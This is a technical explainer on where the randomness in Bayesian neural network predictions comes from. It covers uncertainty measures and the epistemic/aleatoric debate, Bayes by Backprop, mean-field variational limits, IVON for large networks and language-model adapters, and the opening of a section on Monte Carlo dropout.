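# Where the randomness in Bayesian neural network predictions comes from: variational weight posteriors, Monte Carlo dropout and SGLD compared

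## What is a Bayesian neural network, and why do its predictions vary?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed number for each weight. To classify an input, an engineer runs the network several times, each time with different weights drawn from that distribution, and averages the resulting class probabilities. The runs rarely give exactly the same probabilities, and how much they differ is used to estimate how far the prediction can be trusted. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) explains that ordinary networks tend to be overconfident on inputs unlike their training data and cannot return "I don't know".

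An ordinary classifier works as follows. The input x passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one real-valued score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two classes, logits of 2.2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives high probability to the correct labels of the training examples, and it ends with a single setting of the weights. The same input then always gives the same probability vector. That vector doesn't show whether another setting that fits the training data equally well would give the first class a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.90.

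### The posterior and the averaged prediction

The Bayesian treatment keeps those other settings and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w chosen before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to all the labels in the training data D. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the data:

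p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Ordinary training finds one point of this landscape. Maximising the likelihood alone gives the maximum-likelihood weights, and adding a regularisation term, such as a penalty on large weights, gives the highest point of the posterior for a matching prior. A Bayesian network uses the whole posterior, and weighs each setting's prediction by its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

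p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is itself an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and a grid with only ten values for each of a hundred weights would already have 10^100 points. The posterior is also highly irregular in shape, so no standard formula describes it. Even a known posterior would not settle the matter, because the weights reach the output through many nonlinear layers. The usual way out is to take T draws, w_1 to w_T, where a draw is one setting of the weights used for one prediction, and to average:

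p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σ_t p(y | x, w_t)

The prediction is an average of the draws' probabilities, not their logits. If the first of two classes has a logit 4 higher than the second in one draw and equal to it in another, its probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74. Averaging the logits first would give a difference of 2 and a probability of 0.88, which is noticeably more confident.

Practical methods draw from an approximation to the posterior, and they take only finitely many draws. Increasing the number of draws, T, reduces the sampling error but not the error from approximating the posterior.

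### Four kinds of randomness

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.70 for "dog" on Monday and 0.64 on Tuesday. Several things could cause the change, and they are easy to confuse.

Retraining a network on the same data can change its predictions, because training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in small random groups called minibatches. A random-number seed fixes all of these choices. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) treats the seed as another input to training, alongside the data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives this procedural randomness its own variable, which makes it possible to hold the data fixed and ask how much the trained model would still vary. Once training ends, an ordinary network's weights are fixed, so it gives the same prediction every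 time it receives the same input.

Alternatively, the trained model is the same on both days, but the weights drawn for the prediction differ. A Bayesian network adds this randomness on purpose. It causes the spread of a prediction, which is how much the class probabilities for one input vary from draw to draw.

The label is also random, but its randomness could not explain the change from 0.70 to 0.64. If blurred photographs like this one show a dog seven times in ten, then 0.70 is the right answer and the next label is still unpredictable. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes this as the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true p(y | x). More photographs of the same kind will not remove it. An extra measurement, such as a second picture from another angle, might remove it, but that would change the input and therefore the problem.

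Lastly, Monday's and Tuesday's figures may both be averages of ten draws from the same distribution. If single draws are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.2/√10, or about 0.06, which is as large as the gap between the two figures. This Monte Carlo error falls to about 0.006 with a thousand draws, while the spread of single draws stays at 0.2. The two are easy to confuse because both make results change between runs. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that ensembles of separately trained networks seldom have more than five to ten members, because training each one takes a lot of computation, and that such small ensembles can be expected to systematically undersample the less probable regions of the distribution.

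### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of one class's probability across the draws. It is easy to interpret, but a problem with ten classes has ten of them. The other common measures use entropy, which in bits is H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k for a probability vector p. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the maximum is 1 bit.

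Predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean prediction. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual draws' predictions. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between each draw's prediction and the mean prediction, so it is never negative and is 0 only when all draws give the same probabilities.

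Four pairs of draws, for a problem with two classes, show how the measures behave:

| Two draws | Average | Standard deviation | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
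| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The top two rows have the same averaged prediction, an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. Their mutual information differs. It is about 0.53 bits in the top row, where the two networks confidently predict different classes, and 0 in the second row, where both networks predict an even split.

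The bottom two rows have the same standard deviation but different mutual information. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives an approximation that explains the difference. Each class contributes to the mutual information roughly the variance of its probability divided by twice its mean probability (in nats, units of about 1.44 bits). The same variance therefore contributes more when the class's mean probability is lower. For a given mean, standard deviation and mutual information usually rise and fall together, but they can rank two inputs differently when the means differ.

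### Ignorance and noise

Researchers commonly interpret the two parts of predictive entropy as different kinds of uncertainty, with mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, and expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the epistemic part reducible and the aleatoric part irreducible, and illustrate them with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, the uncertainty is aleatoric. A best estimate of 20% based on very little data reflects epistemic uncertainty.

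The argument for interpreting the formulas this way is that if the weights are fixed, no doubt about the model remains, so any entropy left in the prediction must be noise. Since the right weights are unknown, we average that entropy over the draws. The rest of the total entropy must then come from not knowing the weights. In the top row of the table, more data could show which of the two confident networks is right, but the second row has no such disagreement for more data to resolve. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace this interpretation to work by Yarin Gal and others in 2016 and 2017, which adopted a formula earlier researchers had used to choose which examples to label next. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, still describes the interpretation as standard practice.

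Wimmer and colleagues criticized mutual information by listing properties that a measure of ignorance should have and testing it against them. If the draws for a two-class input are spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, the usual way to represent knowing nothing, mutual information is only 0.28 bits and expected entropy is 0.72 bits. Most of the uncertainty therefore counts as noise before anyone has seen any data. If half of the draws are exactly 0 and half exactly 1, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, even though every probability except those two has been ruled out. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

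They also object that mutual information depends on where the draws are located. Draws spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85 are exactly as dispersed as draws spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, yet Alamri and colleagues calculate a mutual information of about 0.043 bits for the first set and 0.039 for the second. The bottom rows of the table show this effect.

Spreading out a belief around an unchanged mean always raises mutual information. Predictive entropy stays the same and expected entropy falls, because entropy is concave, so mutual information, the difference between them, must increase. In the same paper, Wimmer and colleagues wrongly claim that it can fail to rise in this case, but their example compares two beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5.

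Two of the properties on their list conflict. Spreading each point of the even belief out to 0 and 1, while keeping the mean, gives the split belief. Any measure that strictly increases under such spreading must therefore rate the split belief above the even one, so it cannot be highest for the even one. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) describes the same conflict as one between schools of thought. The split belief has the most epistemic uncertainty possible for those who define it as disagreement, but almost none for those who count how many models remain plausible.

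Alamri and colleagues reply that the listed properties are optional modelling choices. They start from a loss function, the rule that scores predictions, and derive the uncertainty measures from it. Logarithmic loss yields entropy and mutual information, which depend on location because the loss penalises errors near 0 and 1 more steeply. Squared loss yields variances, which do not change when a belief shifts without changing shape. This argument seems right and explains why the measures differ, but it leaves open which of them should count as a measure of ignorance.

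Variance is the most developed alternative. Sale and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat each class separately. For a class with probability p, whose average over draws is p̄, the total uncertainty p̄(1 − p̄) is the sum of the average of p(1 − p), read as noise, and the variance of p across draws, read as ignorance. In the top row of the table, that is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split on the grounds that it avoids the violations found in mutual information. Variance does avoid the violation about location, but it is 1/12 for the even belief and 1/4 for the split belief, so it too measures disagreement.

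The same holds for the pairwise measures that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) review in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. One of them averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of draws. It rises sharply when draws conflict and has no upper limit. For draws of (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), it is about 5 bits, while mutual information is 0.99 bits. A version that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant, stays between 0 and 1 bit. For both, the number of comparisons grows with the square of T.

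### Does more data remove it?

Bickford Smith and colleagues found that, with few observations, mutual information was often a poor estimate of ignorance, if ignorance means the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. They compared it with the eventual fall in predictive entropy in models simple enough for exact Bayesian calculation, using 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The estimate depends on the model's own simulation of future data, which is unreliable when data are scarce. Mutual information came closer to the amount that the next single observation would reveal about the parameters. That may be why it works well for choosing which example to label next, where it beat predictive entropy in their experiments.

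They conclude that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each now cover several different quantities, and they propose starting from a decision and its loss instead. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs, and its reducible part is how much that loss is expected to fall after seeing more data from a stated source.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this complaint with an example that has two regions of inputs. All training data come from the first region, where labels are fair coin flips. In the second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, which was set by a fair coin flip. An ideal Bayesian model has 1 bit of uncertainty about a label in the second region, and all of it is mutual information, since knowing the hidden bit would settle the label. More training data from the first region never reduces this uncertainty,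 although a single example from the second would remove it. So ignorance cannot both equal mutual information and be the part that more training data removes.

One reply is that "reducible" was always meant to include data from elsewhere. Young accepts that this restores the agreement, but notes that people who use the measure generally mean more of the same data. Alamri and colleagues report a similar defence of the distinction by Sale and others in 2026, which holds that what counts as reducible is relative to a stated set-up and that the alleged failures belong to particular formulas. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise call the split a modelling convention, since a different choice of features or model class can move the same variability from one side to the other. Both the critics and the defenders therefore require the user to say which data and which model "reducible" refers to.

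Experiments give some further reason for caution. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on images of handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, and compared them with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network. As the training set grew from 1% to 100% of its full size, the noise in the images did not change, but expected entropy started high and fell in three of four cases, so the estimate of noise included a good deal of ignorance. Their test with images shrunk to 3 by 3 pixels is weaker evidence. Mutual information mostly stayed low while accuracy collapsed, but shrinking an image destroys information, and expected entropy did rise, as a measure of noise should. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison of twelve methods by Mucsányi and others in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning that inputs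 that scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

Every formula above returns a number for any T probability vectors, but what that number means depends on how the vectors were produced. Young examines ensembles of separately trained networks and finds two regimes in which their disagreement is largely unrelated to the ideal model's mutual information. When training leads every member to the same predictor, disagreement falls to zero even though real ignorance remains. When the members fit a fixed dataset exactly, their variance is left over from the random starting weights, and the engineer sets its scale. In Young's experiments, the formula for this leftover variance matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

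The source of randomness in a Bayesian neural network's predictions depends on the method. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to approximate the posterior over the weights, then samples weights from it for each prediction. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off units at prediction time, as dropout does during training, so each run uses a different part of the same trained network. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to the minibatch gradient steps of training and saves the weights from late steps as approximate samples from the posterior.

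## How does sampling a variational weight posterior change a prediction?

In its most common form, a variational network stores two numbers for each weight, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the distribution the weight is sampled from. The spread of the predictions depends on the learned σ values and on the activations that the weights multiply.

### The training objective

Let q(w|θ) be the variational posterior, where θ stands for all the means and standard deviations. Training looks for the θ that brings q closest to the true posterior P(w|D), with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

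KL[q(w|θ) || P(w|D)] = E_q[log q(w|θ) − log P(w|D)]

Here E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. Substituting Bayes' theorem for P(w|D) separates out the intractable evidence P(D):

KL[q(w|θ) || P(w|D)] = KL[q(w|θ) || P(w)] − E_q[log P(D|w)] + log P(D)

The evidence doesn't depend on θ, and dropping it leaves a cost that a program can estimate:

F(θ) = KL[q(w|θ) || P(w)] − E_q[log P(D|w)]

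The first term, the complexity cost, grows as q moves away from the prior. The second, the likelihood cost, falls as the sampled networks give higher probability to the training labels. Since the divergence from the true posterior cannot be negative, −F is at most log P(D), so it is usually called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

### Bayes by Backprop

Hinton and van Camp proposed this kind of training for neural networks in 1993, and Graves revived it in 2011. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, then showed how to get unbiased gradients of F from ordinary backpropagation, including for priors that are not Gaussian. They called the algorithm Bayes by Backprop. Its variational posterior is mean-field, with an independent Gaussian for each weight. One training step runs as follows:

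1. Draw ε ~ N(0, I), one standard normal number per weight.
2. Set w = μ + log(1 + exp(ρ)) ∘ ε, where ∘ multiplies element by element.
3. Compute f(w, θ) = log q(w|θ) − log P(w) − log P(D|w), with θ = (μ, ρ).
4. Compute the gradient for the mean, Δμ = ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ.
5. Compute the gradient for the noise parameter, Δρ = (∂f/∂w) · ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
6. Subtract αΔμ from μ and αΔρ from ρ, where α is the learning rate.

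The standard deviation σ is written as log(1 + exp(ρ)) so that it is positive for any ρ. All the randomness in w comes from ε, whose distribution is fixed. Once ε is drawn, w is a differentiable function of μ and ρ, so backpropagation can compute gradients for both.

For a Gaussian q, the gradients simplify. Let g be the gradient of −log P(w) − log P(D|w) with respect to w, which is what an ordinary network with a regularisation term would use. The terms from log q cancel in the gradient for the mean, leaving Δμ = g. The mean therefore follows the usual gradient, except that the program computes it at randomly perturbed weights. The other gradient becomes

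Δρ = (εg − 1/σ) / (1 + exp(−ρ))

The −1/σ part always pushes σ up. The εg part pushes it down wherever noise in the weight makes the loss worse.

Because the program evaluates log q and log P at the sampled weights, it needs no formula for the KL term, and this leaves the choice of prior open. Blundell and colleagues chose a scale mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero:

P(w) = Π_j [π N(w_j | 0, σ₁²) + (1 − π) N(w_j | 0, σ₂²)], with σ₁ > σ₂

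"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" uses a prior that mixes two zero-mean Gaussians, a wide one with standard deviation σ₁ between about 0.14 and 1 and a narrow one with σ₂ between about 0.0003 and 0.0025. The narrow component keeps many weights close to zero, while the wide one allows the rest to be larger. The values of σ₁ and σ₂ were chosen on validation data. Adjusting them by gradient descent worked worse, apparently because the few prior parameters quickly fit the poor weights at the start of training and then kept the weights near those values.

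The complexity cost belongs to the whole dataset, so adding all of it to each of M minibatches counts it M times. Graves gave every minibatch a share of 1/M. Blundell and colleagues preferred a share of 2^(M−i)/(2^M − 1) for minibatch i, which also sums to one over a pass through the data. The first minibatch then gets about half of the complexity cost and the second about a quarter. By the twentieth, the share is around one millionth, and the data determine almost the entire gradient.

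On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, whether the method improved on ordinary training depended on the prior. With 1,200 units in each of two hidden layers, the test error was 1.32% with the mixture prior and 2.04% with a single Gaussian, compared with 1.88% for ordinary training and 1.36% for dropout.

### From weight noise to prediction noise

To classify a new input, the program averages the outputs of T forward passes, drawing a fresh ε, and so a new weight vector, for each pass. Because μ and ρ stay fixed, ε is the only source of variation among the outputs.

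The effect is easiest to calculate for one linear unit. It receives activations h_j and computes a = Σ_j w_j h_j. The weights are independent Gaussians, so their variances add:

mean of a = Σ_j μ_j h_j, variance of a = Σ_j h_j² σ_j²

With 100 activations equal to 1 and a σ of 0.1 for every weight, the output has a standard deviation of 1. Doubling the activations doubles it. An activation of zero adds no noise, however large the σ of its weight. Zeros are common with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input. Software can also draw the output directly from its distribution instead of drawing the weights, a technique called local reparameterisation.

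Suppose a is the logit of a two-class network. If a has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, draws one standard deviation below and above the mean give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95. If the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is still 1, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.999.

In deeper layers the activations also vary between draws. If they are independent, each activation adds three terms to the variance of a: σ_j² times its squared mean, μ_j² times its variance, and σ_j² times its variance. The second term doesn't depend on σ_j, so noise from earlier layers can reach a even through a weight that has no noise of its own.

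Many of the noisy weights may contribute little to the prediction. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights of a trained MNIST network by |μ|/σ and set the lowest to zero. Removing 75% of the weights left the test error at 1.24%, and removing 95% raised it only to 1.29%.

Making a prediction with T forward passes takes T times the computation of a single pass. Klein's *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) avoided repeated passes by treating the activations as Gaussian too and computing their means and variances layer by layer in a single pass. On embedded processors, this was several orders of magnitude faster than naive sampling.

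### What sets σ

Training settles where the two parts of Δρ balance. Averaged over ε, the product εg equals σ times the average curvature of the regularised loss in the direction of that weight. With a Gaussian prior, the balance is at

σ² = 1/(N h + s₀)

where N is the number of training examples, h is the average curvature that one example contributes, and s₀ is the prior precision, one divided by the prior variance. (In this formula h is a curvature and no longer an activation.) Take a prior variance of 1 and a curvature of 0.01. A hundred examples give a σ of 0.71, ten thousand give 0.10 and a million give 0.01. If the curvature is zero, σ stays at its prior value of 1 for any amount of data. More data therefore quieten only the weights that the labels constrain. A narrower prior reduces the noise in every weight, and it does so most where the data constrain the weight least.

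Engineers often multiply the KL term by a number T below 1, called the temperature (here T no longer counts draws). This is the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/T, and it changes the balance to σ² = 1/(N h/T + s₀). A "cold posterior" raises the prior to that power as well, which multiplies the whole variance by T. For a prior variance of 1, a constrained weight with N h = 99 and a temperature of 0.1, the results are:

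| Objective | σ of the constrained weight | σ of a weight with zero curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Full KL term | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| KL term multiplied by 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Cold posterior | 0.03 | 0.32 |

### One mode, independent weights

The KL divergence in the objective is an average over draws from q, not from the true posterior. It is large when q often produces weights that are very improbable under the posterior, but weights that q never produces add nothing to it. Suppose the posterior over one weight has two equal peaks, or modes, at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian that covers only one mode has a divergence of 0.69 nats. A Gaussian with the mean and variance of the entire posterior has a divergence of about 2.1 nats, because it often produces weights near zero, where the posterior has almost no probability. The best Gaussian therefore covers only one mode,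 and networks from the other almost never appear among the draws.

Within the mode it fits, a mean-field approximation ignores the correlations between weights. When the true posterior is Gaussian, the best independent fit gives each weight the variance it would have if all the others were held fixed. That variance is never more than the weight's true variance, which is why people usually say that mean-field methods underestimate uncertainty.

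Mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of predictions. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression, where they could compute the exact variance. They proved that, with a prior that is equally wide in all directions, the mean-field variance of the prediction, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact one. The inequality reverses when the average is taken over inputs spread evenly in all directions.

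Sampling from a mean-field posterior can make a prediction vary too much because it ignores correlations between weights. In the extreme case where all the features of an input are equal, the data constrain only the sum of the weights. When one weight is high in a draw from the exact posterior, others are low, so the sum varies little. A mean-field posterior draws each weight independently and loses this compensation. For an input of length one, with a prior variance of 1 and an exact posterior variance of 0.01 for the prediction, the mean-field variance is 0.09 with 10 weights and 0.91 with 1,000. Without any data, it would be 1.

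### Depth helps, width hurts

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that a mean-field posterior, which treats the weights as independent, loses little in deep networks. In a network without nonlinearities, the weight matrices multiply into a single product matrix. Each entry of the product is a sum over many paths through the layers, and different entries share some of the same weights, so they can be correlated even when the underlying weights are independent. With three or more layers of weights, any two entries can have a non-zero covariance. Part of this result extends to networks with piecewise-linear units, which behave like a linear network in a small region around each input. They also prove that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can come as close as desired to any predictive distribution for regression that meets some smoothness conditions.

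As a test, they drew posterior samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an accurate but computationally intensive sampler, for networks with about 1,000 weights on a small two-class problem. They fitted two Gaussians to a single mode of the samples, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks, but this effect shrank rapidly with depth.

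Their evidence from large networks is more mixed than their conclusion suggests. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they compared published results for SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights reached late in ordinary training. For a 152-layer network, the independent version had the higher accuracy, 80.0% against 79.1%. But its expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.057 against 0.028, which is substantially worse if the draws are meant to measure confidence. SWAG also doesn't minimise the variational objective, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about networks trained on that objective.

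In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for wide networks. Their theorem covers odd activation functions, such as tanh, which satisfy φ(−z) = −φ(z). For a fixed dataset with Gaussian noise, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the width M grows.

The proof first bounds the average output of the network. With one hidden layer and D input features, the average output for an input x is at most

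2 (1 + ‖x‖/√D) · KL[q || P(w)] / √M

Moving the output by a fixed amount would require the KL divergence between q and the prior to grow with √M. The best q can't have an arbitrarily large divergence, because setting q equal to the prior makes it zero, so any increase must be outweighed by a better fit to the data, and the fit can improve only up to a limit that doesn't depend on width. The average output therefore shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider, although the true posterior of the same wide network does learn from the data.

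A two-class classifier in this state would give every input an averaged probability of one half, while predictions from single weight draws would still vary as widely as before training. For classifiers, Coker and colleagues proved only that the mean and variance of the logit return to their prior values, and conjectured that the full distribution does too. Their bounds are also too loose to be very informative about networks of ordinary size. For ReLU, which is not an odd function, they constructed a dataset on which the fit never reverts to the prior, although wider ReLU networks still fitted the data worse than narrower ones in their experiments.

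The two theorems are compatible. Farquhar and colleagues show that a good mean-field distribution exists, but warn that it may score badly on the variational objective. Coker and colleagues show that in a wide enough network of the kind they study, a bad one scores better on that objective.

The common remedy is to down-weight the KL term. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Majewski and colleagues, 2022) derives a multiplier proportional to the number of observations divided by the number of neurons, and advises care in interpreting the resulting uncertainty. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) shows why, using wide linear networks with one hidden layer and a temperature of τ/M^c, where τ and c are constants. The mean prediction leaves its prior value at c = 1/2, but the variance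 doesn't change until c = 1. By then the mean has passed the correct value and reached the least-squares prediction, which ignores the prior.

In their simulation, the exact posterior in the limit of infinite width had a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25 at the test input. The temperature schedule that recovered the mean left the variance near its prior value of 0.5, while the one that recovered the variance gave a mean of 2.05. No schedule of this form recovers both. In linear regression, Odgers and colleagues found that a cold posterior avoids this trade-off because it narrows the distribution without moving its mean. But the best temperature was lower for inputs like the training data than for unfamiliar ones, so a single temperature could not correct both kinds of input.

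### Large networks and language-model adapters

For years these problems kept variational training to small networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, changed this with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It is still mean-field and Gaussian, but it finds σ differently from Bayes by Backprop. At each step IVON draws weights w from q, computes the minibatch gradient there, and multiplies it by (w − μ)/σ². The average of this product is the curvature h, by the same identity that made σ settle in Bayes by Backprop. IVON keeps a running average of h, uses it to scale the step for the mean, and sets

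σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

where δ is the weight decay, which plays the role of the prior, and λ is usually the number of training examples. The cost is close to that of Adam, a standard optimiser that scales its steps in a similar way.

Shen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 773 million weights from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, IVON reached 92.7% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.008, compared with 91.1% and 0.053 for Bayes by Backprop.

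*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) applies IVON to language-model adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a large model's weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. IVON samples only those two matrices, so the spread of the predictions does not reflect uncertainty about the frozen weights.

Both groups also tested their networks with every weight set to its mean, which isolates the effect of sampling. The image classifiers averaged 64 draws and the language model, Llama-3.2-3B on six sets of commonsense questions, averaged 10:

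| Network and task | Accuracy, mean weights | Accuracy, averaged draws | Calibration error, mean weights | Calibration error, averaged draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.3% | 77.5% | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 75.1% | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 62.4% | 62.7% | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA | 80.8% | 80.7% | 0.133 | 0.101 |

Sampling hardly changed accuracy, but it made the confidence more realistic, sometimes by a lot. The gain was small for another network on TinyImageNet, PreResNet-110, whose calibration error only fell from 0.053 to 0.049.

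On the language-model task, AdamW had an accuracy of 79.5% and a calibration error of 0.187. BLoB, a version of Bayes by Backprop for adapters, had a lower calibration error than IVON when sampled (0.054), but its accuracy fell to 78.4%. Some of IVON's improvement comes from a separate step, in which Cong and colleagues set the 10% of adapter weights with the highest variance to zero. Drawing and updating the weights took less than 1% of the time of a training step.

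Raising λ reduces the noise. With h and δ fixed, multiplying λ by four halves every σ. Cong and colleagues raised λ fivefold at test time on exam questions unlike the training data, and accuracy rose from 41.8% to 42.9% with almost no change in calibration. That gain is small next to the standard errors for individual subjects. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) instead lowers λ so that a language model gives more varied answers during reinforcement learning. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) warns that a small λ can make training unstable, and recommends values far above the number of examples when the dataset is very small. Following that advice makes σ depend on the tuning of λ as well as on the data.

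Later variants of IVON have brought modest gains so far. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) describes one that gave a 125-million-weight GPT-2 lower perplexity than plain IVON did, but tripling IVON's batch size had a similar effect for the same amount of computation. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) adapts the optimiser to differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example.

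IVON can also fail on very small problems. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds for a network with 83 weights and 200 training examples, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. Given the advice about λ, trouble is expected on small datasets, so this result is little evidence about large networks. Odgers and colleagues tested width more directly by using IVON to train two networks, with layers of 16 and 512 units, on the same one-dimensional curve. Both means fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network was much less certain, even where it had training data.

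IVON's success with GPT-2 is compatible with the theorem of Coker and colleagues, which keeps the dataset fixed as the width grows and applies to the best possible q under the full KL term. GPT-2 had dozens of training tokens for every weight, and Zhang and Randrianarisoa point out that gradient-based training of a wide network may not reach the optimum they analyze. Good accuracy and calibration also don't show that σ matches the width of the true posterior, since a network with well-chosen means and moderate noise could achieve both.

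## How does leaving dropout on change a prediction?

Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units for each prediction, stores only one number per weight. The spread of its predictions depends on the dropout rate, which engineers usually choose by hand, and on how many units contribute to each logit.

### Dropout in training and at test time

Hinton, Srivastava and others introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting. During training, the program draws a number for each unit in the layers that use dropout, 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and multiplies the unit's activation by it. It uses the same zeros and ones, called the mask, to compute the gradients, then draws a new mask for the next example. Most software also divides the remaining activations by p to keep the average input to the next layer the same.

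Practitioners usually switch dropout off at test time and use every unit. One pass through the full network then approximates the average prediction of all the thinned networks, and the two are equal if the network is linear.

Monte Carlo dropout leaves the masks on during prediction. It runs the input through the network T times, with fresh masks each time, and averages the T probability vectors. Any network trained with dropout can do this without retraining, and the passes can run in parallel. Srivastava and others averaged predictions this way in 2014. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) added the argument that the masks are draws from an approximate posterior.

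### The variational argument

The argument shows that ordinary dropout training minimises, approximately, the same kind of cost as Bayes by Backprop. It goes as follows:

1. Let M be the trained weight matrix of one layer, and define a random matrix W = M·diag(z), where each z_j is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A zero in position j wipes out column j of M, which has the same effect as switching off unit j in the layer below. The distribution of W is the variational posterior q, and M holds its parameters.
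2. Write down the usual variational cost, −E_q[log P(D|W)] + KL[q || P(W)].
3. Estimate the likelihood term with one random mask per training example. This gives exactly the loss that dropout training computes.
4. Give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/l², where l is called the length-scale. The KL term is then approximately (p l²/2)‖M‖² plus a constant, where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights.
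5. Divide everything by the number of training examples N. The KL term becomes an ordinary weight-decay penalty λ‖M‖².

In regression there is one more quantity, the precision τ, which is one divided by the variance of the noise in the labels. Matching the two costs gives λ = pl²/(2Nτ), or

τ = pl²/(2Nλ)

Here p is the keep probability. The same paper reports its experiments using the dropout rate, 1 − p, and later work sometimes uses p for the rate, so formulas need checking before use.

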